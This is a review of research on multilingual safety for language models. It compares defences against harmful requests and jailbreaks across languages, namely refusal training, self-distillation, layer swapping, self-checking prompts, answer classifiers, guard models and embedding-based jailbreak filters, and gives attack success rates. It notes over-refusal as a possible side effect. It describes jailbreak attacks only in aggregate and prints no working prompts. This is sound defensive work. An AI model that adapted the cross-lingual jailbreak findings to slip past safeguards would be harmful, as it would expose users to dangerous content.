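English-only training left noticeably higher attack success rates in lower-resource languages, especially in the larger model. Training on an equal mixture of all 12 languages gave the lowest average rate in both models, followed by a mixture of six high-resource languages. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell by less than 0.6 points.

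These comparisons changed the amount of data as well as the languages. The English set had 2,889 examples and the 12-language set had 34,668, so some of the advantage could come from having more refusals. A fairer test would divide the same number of examples among more languages.

The attack success rates for Polish and Czech rose and fell together across the training mixtures, as did those for Portuguese and Spanish. This suggests that refusals transfer more easily between related languages. If so, training on Turkish refusals might help in Azerbaijani or Kazakh, and vice versa, but the experiment doesn't test this.

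Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on RefusEU on MultiJail and found an average attack success rate of 0.0%, even in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. However, a model that refused every prompt would also score 0.0%.

### Self-distillation: training without example answers

Good refusals in dozens of languages are expensive to produce. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoid writing any. Their method uses a model's own behaviour in English to train it in other languages, and it needs only harmful questions with their translations. It works like this:

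1. Make two copies of the same model, called the teacher and the student.
2. Give the student a harmful question in the target language, such as Bengali.
3. Give the teacher the same question along with its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the target language.
4. Let one copy write an answer. In the "on-policy" version of the method this is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
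5. At every token of that answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to the possible next tokens.
6. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and leave the teacher unchanged.

The training minimizes this quantity:

loss = (1/L) Σₜ wₜ Σᵥ p_S(v) log[p_S(v) ÷ p_T(v)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t. The inner sum, called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two copies give every token the same probability.

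The weight wₜ focuses training on tokens where the teacher is confident but the student gives the teacher's top choice a low probability. It equals the teacher's certainty score times one minus the student's probability for that choice. If the certainty score is 0.9 and the student's probability is 20%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student's probability is 95%, the weight falls to 0.045. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 over the answer.

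Qin and colleagues trained on XSafety questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested on MultiJail. Their ASR counts invalid answers as failures. The table compares the original models with ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers and with on-policy self-distillation:

| Language | Llama-3-8B, original | Fine-tuned | Self-distilled | Qwen3-8B, original | Fine-tuned | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
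| Italian | 22.5% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Arabic (trained) | 11.4% | 11.1% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Bengali (trained) | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 67.6% |
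| Javanese | 39.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 35.9% | 16.8% |

Self-distillation also preserved general ability. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%, and its multilingual maths score rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the knowledge score to 17.7%, which is worse than guessing on four-option questions, so it is a weak baseline. Neuwinger and colleagues' fine-tuning, which included general instruction data, did far less damage. MPO, an earlier multilingual preference method, is a better comparison because it kept Llama's knowledge score at 47.9%. MPO's average ASR was 11.8%, compared with 2.0% for self-distillation.

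The English question and the reasoning instruction both matter. Without the instruction, Llama's average attack success rate was 7.0% and its knowledge score fell to 30.3%. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal in place of both was worse, with an attack success rate of 11.6% and a knowledge score of 18.6%.

The method depends on a model that already refuses well in a high-resource language, because the teacher passes on those refusals. Each pass through the data also takes about 2 times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning for Llama-3-8B, and 2.7 times as much for Qwen3-8B. The main comparison measures ASR and general ability but not over-refusal. Over-refusal is worth checking because the self-distilled Llama had a lower ASR than its teacher (2.0% against 3.8%), perhaps by learning to refuse more broadly.

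### Why Swahili stayed near 95% in Qwen3-8B

Seven of the training methods that Qin and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B, including ordinary fine-tuning, left its Swahili failure rate between 94% and 96%. Among the rival training methods, only MPO and an earlier distillation method called SDRRL did better, at 72.4% and 77.1%. The rates are probably this high because the model writes Swahili very badly. Invalid answers count as failures, and training on refusals in four other languages doesn't teach a model to write Swahili.

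The off-policy version of self-distillation supports this. Its Swahili failure rate was 63.8%, made up of 57.1 points of invalid answers and 6.7 points of unsafe answers. About 16% of the valid answers were unsafe.

In one example from Qin and colleagues, the original model misread a question about sexual exploitation as one about wedding costs, then kept repeating a few Swahili words. A version trained with preference comparisons did much the same. The self-distilled model recognized in its English reasoning that the question was harmful but still wrote an irrelevant answer in Swahili, apparently because it had learned to detect the harm but couldn't express a refusal.

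One example can't establish how often this happens, and Qin and colleagues break down the Swahili failures only for the self-distilled models, so the 95% can't be read as a rate of dangerous answers. It does mean that Swahili speakers would get almost nothing useful from the model. On-policy self-distillation cut Qwen's average failure rate from 21.7% to 10.0% with Swahili included, and from 13.5% to 3.6% without it, which is a much larger relative improvement.

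### Combining the weights of two models

Developers often fine-tune a model on ordinary text in one language to make it better at that language, but this can weaken its refusals. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, repair such models by replacing some of their layers with layers from a safer copy.

They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in the target language. For each layer, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in each copy and expressed this as a share of that copy's total change:

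d = share of the safety copy's change − share of the language copy's change

For each layer, d is the layer's share of the safety copy's change minus its share of the language copy's change. If d is above 0.001, the layer in the combined model comes from the safety copy. If d is below −0.001, it comes from the language copy. Otherwise, it is the average of the two. For example, a layer with 3.4% of the safety copy's change and 3.0% of the language copy's has a d of 0.004, so it comes from the safety copy. The combined model needs no further training.

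Shin and Hwang tested the method on MultiJail with two judges, Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard. These are the unsafe rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemma's figure first:

| Language | Original | Language copy | English safety copy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% / 36.1% | 57.9% / 54.8% | 11.8% / 12.4% | 12.8% / 11.8% |
| Bengali | 42.8% / 36.6% | 50.0% / 36.9% | 20.0% / 16.6% | 31.2% / 24.8% |
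| Swahili | 55.9% / 14.7% | 58.5% / 17.8% | 33.4% / 10.3% | 48.8% / 13.6% |
| Telugu | 47.4% / 42.8% | 49.3% / 41.8% | 31.5% / 24.9% | 32.6% / 24.5% |

The combined models were safer than the language copies in every case, with by far the largest gain in Korean. But the copy trained only on English safety examples was usually even safer. Layer swapping is therefore useful mainly when someone wants the language copy's other skills. Shin and Hwang report that the combined models did about as well as the language copies on general tests, while the English safety copy did worse in most languages other than English.

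For Qwen3-8B, the method mostly undid damage from the language training. In Korean, with Gemma as the judge, the unsafe rate was 10.7% for the original model, 44.6% for the language-trained copy and 6.4% for the combined model. Averaged over the four languages, the combined model was only 1 to 3 percentage points safer than the original. None of the benchmarks measured over-refusal.

Other methods make smaller edits. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one that changes a sparse set of weights and another, Soteria, that adjusts only the attention heads most responsible for harmful answers in a given language. Both reportedly reduce harmful answers with little loss of ability. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, adding a refusal direction to a model's activations was a less successful defence, and the average attack success rate rose by 1 to 2 points in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

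### Asking the model to check itself

Atil and colleagues tested a defence that needs no training, a prompt that tells the model to verify that its answer is safe. They report the relative change in the unsafe rate. The table converts their HarmBench results for direct requests into rates before and after the check:

| Model | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 0.5% |
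| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 28.0% → 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% → 11.5% | 46.5% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% → 8.0% | 12.5% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 26.5% → 23.0% |

Averaged over the six models, the rate fell from 20.8% to 15.3% in Turkish. It also fell from 16.7% to 10.9% in Korean, 10.5% to 7.4% in Arabic, 26.9% to 21.5% in Bengali, 24.3% to 13.7% in Swahili and 31.5% to 21.1% in Telugu. It fell by only 1 to 2 points in Spanish and German and hardly changed in Chinese.

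In English, the average ASR rose from 7.2% to 8.9% because the three smallest models became less safe. The gap between Turkish and English halved, partly because of this rise. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap reversed, but the model gave more unsafe answers overall. A narrower gap is an improvement only if the ASR doesn't rise in either language.

Atil and colleagues suggest that self-checking works better in stronger models because they follow instructions better. The difference between models was even larger with jailbreak prompts. For one kind of Turkish jailbreak, the check cut Claude Sonnet 4's ASR from 44.0% to 0.5%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 92.0% to 89.5%. The test sets contained only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the check causes over-refusal.

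### Filters outside the model

A filter can block a harmful answer after the model has written it. Atil and colleagues trained a small classifier on the answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to HarmBench's direct requests in all ten languages. They then tested it on answers from other models and on answers to jailbreak prompts.

When the other five models answered direct requests, one of the best versions of the filter caught 89% of the bad answers, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were bad. On answers to the two kinds of jailbreak prompt that the team tested, the best versions caught 89% to 99% of the bad answers, and 78% to 89% of the answers they flagged were bad. Flags were correct more often on jailbreak prompts partly because those prompts produce many more bad answers, which makes a flag more likely to be correct even if the filter is no better at telling good answers from bad.

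A false alarm in this test usually does little harm, because the blocked answer was already a refusal. Blocking useful answers to harmless requests would do much more harm, but the test didn't measure that. The way the team built the filter also affected which languages it handled best and worst.

Larger guard models do the same job with a language model. Lemofouet and colleagues review several:

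- CultureGuard, trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, outperformed models trained on translated English data.
- SEALGuard, for South-East Asian languages, improved on the English-centred LlamaGuard by 48% in its rate of successful defence.
- MrGuard writes out its reasoning before deciding and improved average accuracy, measured by F1 score, by more than 15% across eight languages.
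- ConsistentGuard outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples.

The review does not name Turkish among the languages for these models. It also cites work on toxic text which found that, for low-resource languages, translating a message into English before classifying it usually worked better than using a multilingual classifier. Translating first may be practical for Turkish, but it adds the risk of translation errors.

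Qwen3Guard, one of Shin and Hwang's two judges, is also a multilingual guard model. Its results differed from Gemma's by less than 2 points on the original Llama's Korean answers but by 41 points on the Swahili ones. Qwen3Guard may have missed most of the unsafe Swahili answers, or Gemma may have mislabelled many harmless or meaningless ones as unsafe, and we can't tell which without labels from Swahili speakers. A judge's good accuracy in one language is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy in another.

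Filters can also screen requests before they reach the model. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares each request with 13,811 known English jailbreak prompts. A multilingual embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the filter blocks any request whose numbers are close enough to those of a known jailbreak prompt.

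They translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic and allowed the filter at most one false alarm per 100 safe requests. It then caught 79% to 88% of translated attacks that followed standard templates, but only 5% to 6% in a more varied set of unsafe requests. On a third set, from the same source as the filter's own list, they report that it prevented 96% of successful jailbreaks. Under the strict false-alarm limit, however, it caught only 20% to 23% of the translated attacks in that set. With a looser setting, it caught 98% of the set's English attacks but also blocked 80% of safe English requests. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the filter would work in practice.

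### Which remedies have been tested in Turkish?

The studies use different models, prompts and judges, so the table compares each remedy's requirements and known drawbacks instead of ranking the remedies by attack success rate.

| Remedy | Data needed | Languages tested | Turkish ASR | Over-refusal | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on multilingual refusals (MSafeTemp) | Prompts and answers in 44 languages, plus general instructions | 60 | 29.2% → 2.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Llama in Turkish: 1.1% → 9.5% | Llama's maths score fell by 15.5 points |
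| Self-distillation | Translated harmful questions, no answers | 10 | Not tested | Not in the main comparison | Little change |
| Layer swapping | 2,000 English safety examples and 70,000–80,000 instructions per language | Korean, Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | Not tested | Not measured | Close to the language copy |
| Self-checking prompt | None | 10 | 20.8% → 15.3% (average of six models) | Not measured | Model weights unchanged |
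| Answer classifier | Labelled answers from one model | 10, including Turkish | No ASR after filtering | Not measured on harmless requests | Model unchanged |
| Comparison with English jailbreaks | 13,811 English prompts | English, Russian, Chinese, Arabic | Not tested | Up to 1% false alarms at the strict setting | Model unchanged |

For a developer who can retrain a model, the Turkish evidence best supports training on multilingual refusals followed by preference training, as long as the developer also tests the model on harmless Turkish requests. A company that uses someone else's model has to rely on prompts and filters. Self-checking is a reasonable first step with a strong model, but with a weak one it may do more harm than good in English.

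Self-distillation would be comparatively easy to try in Turkish because it needs only a Turkish translation of the XSafety questions. A matched set of harmless questions would show whether the lower ASR came with more refusals.
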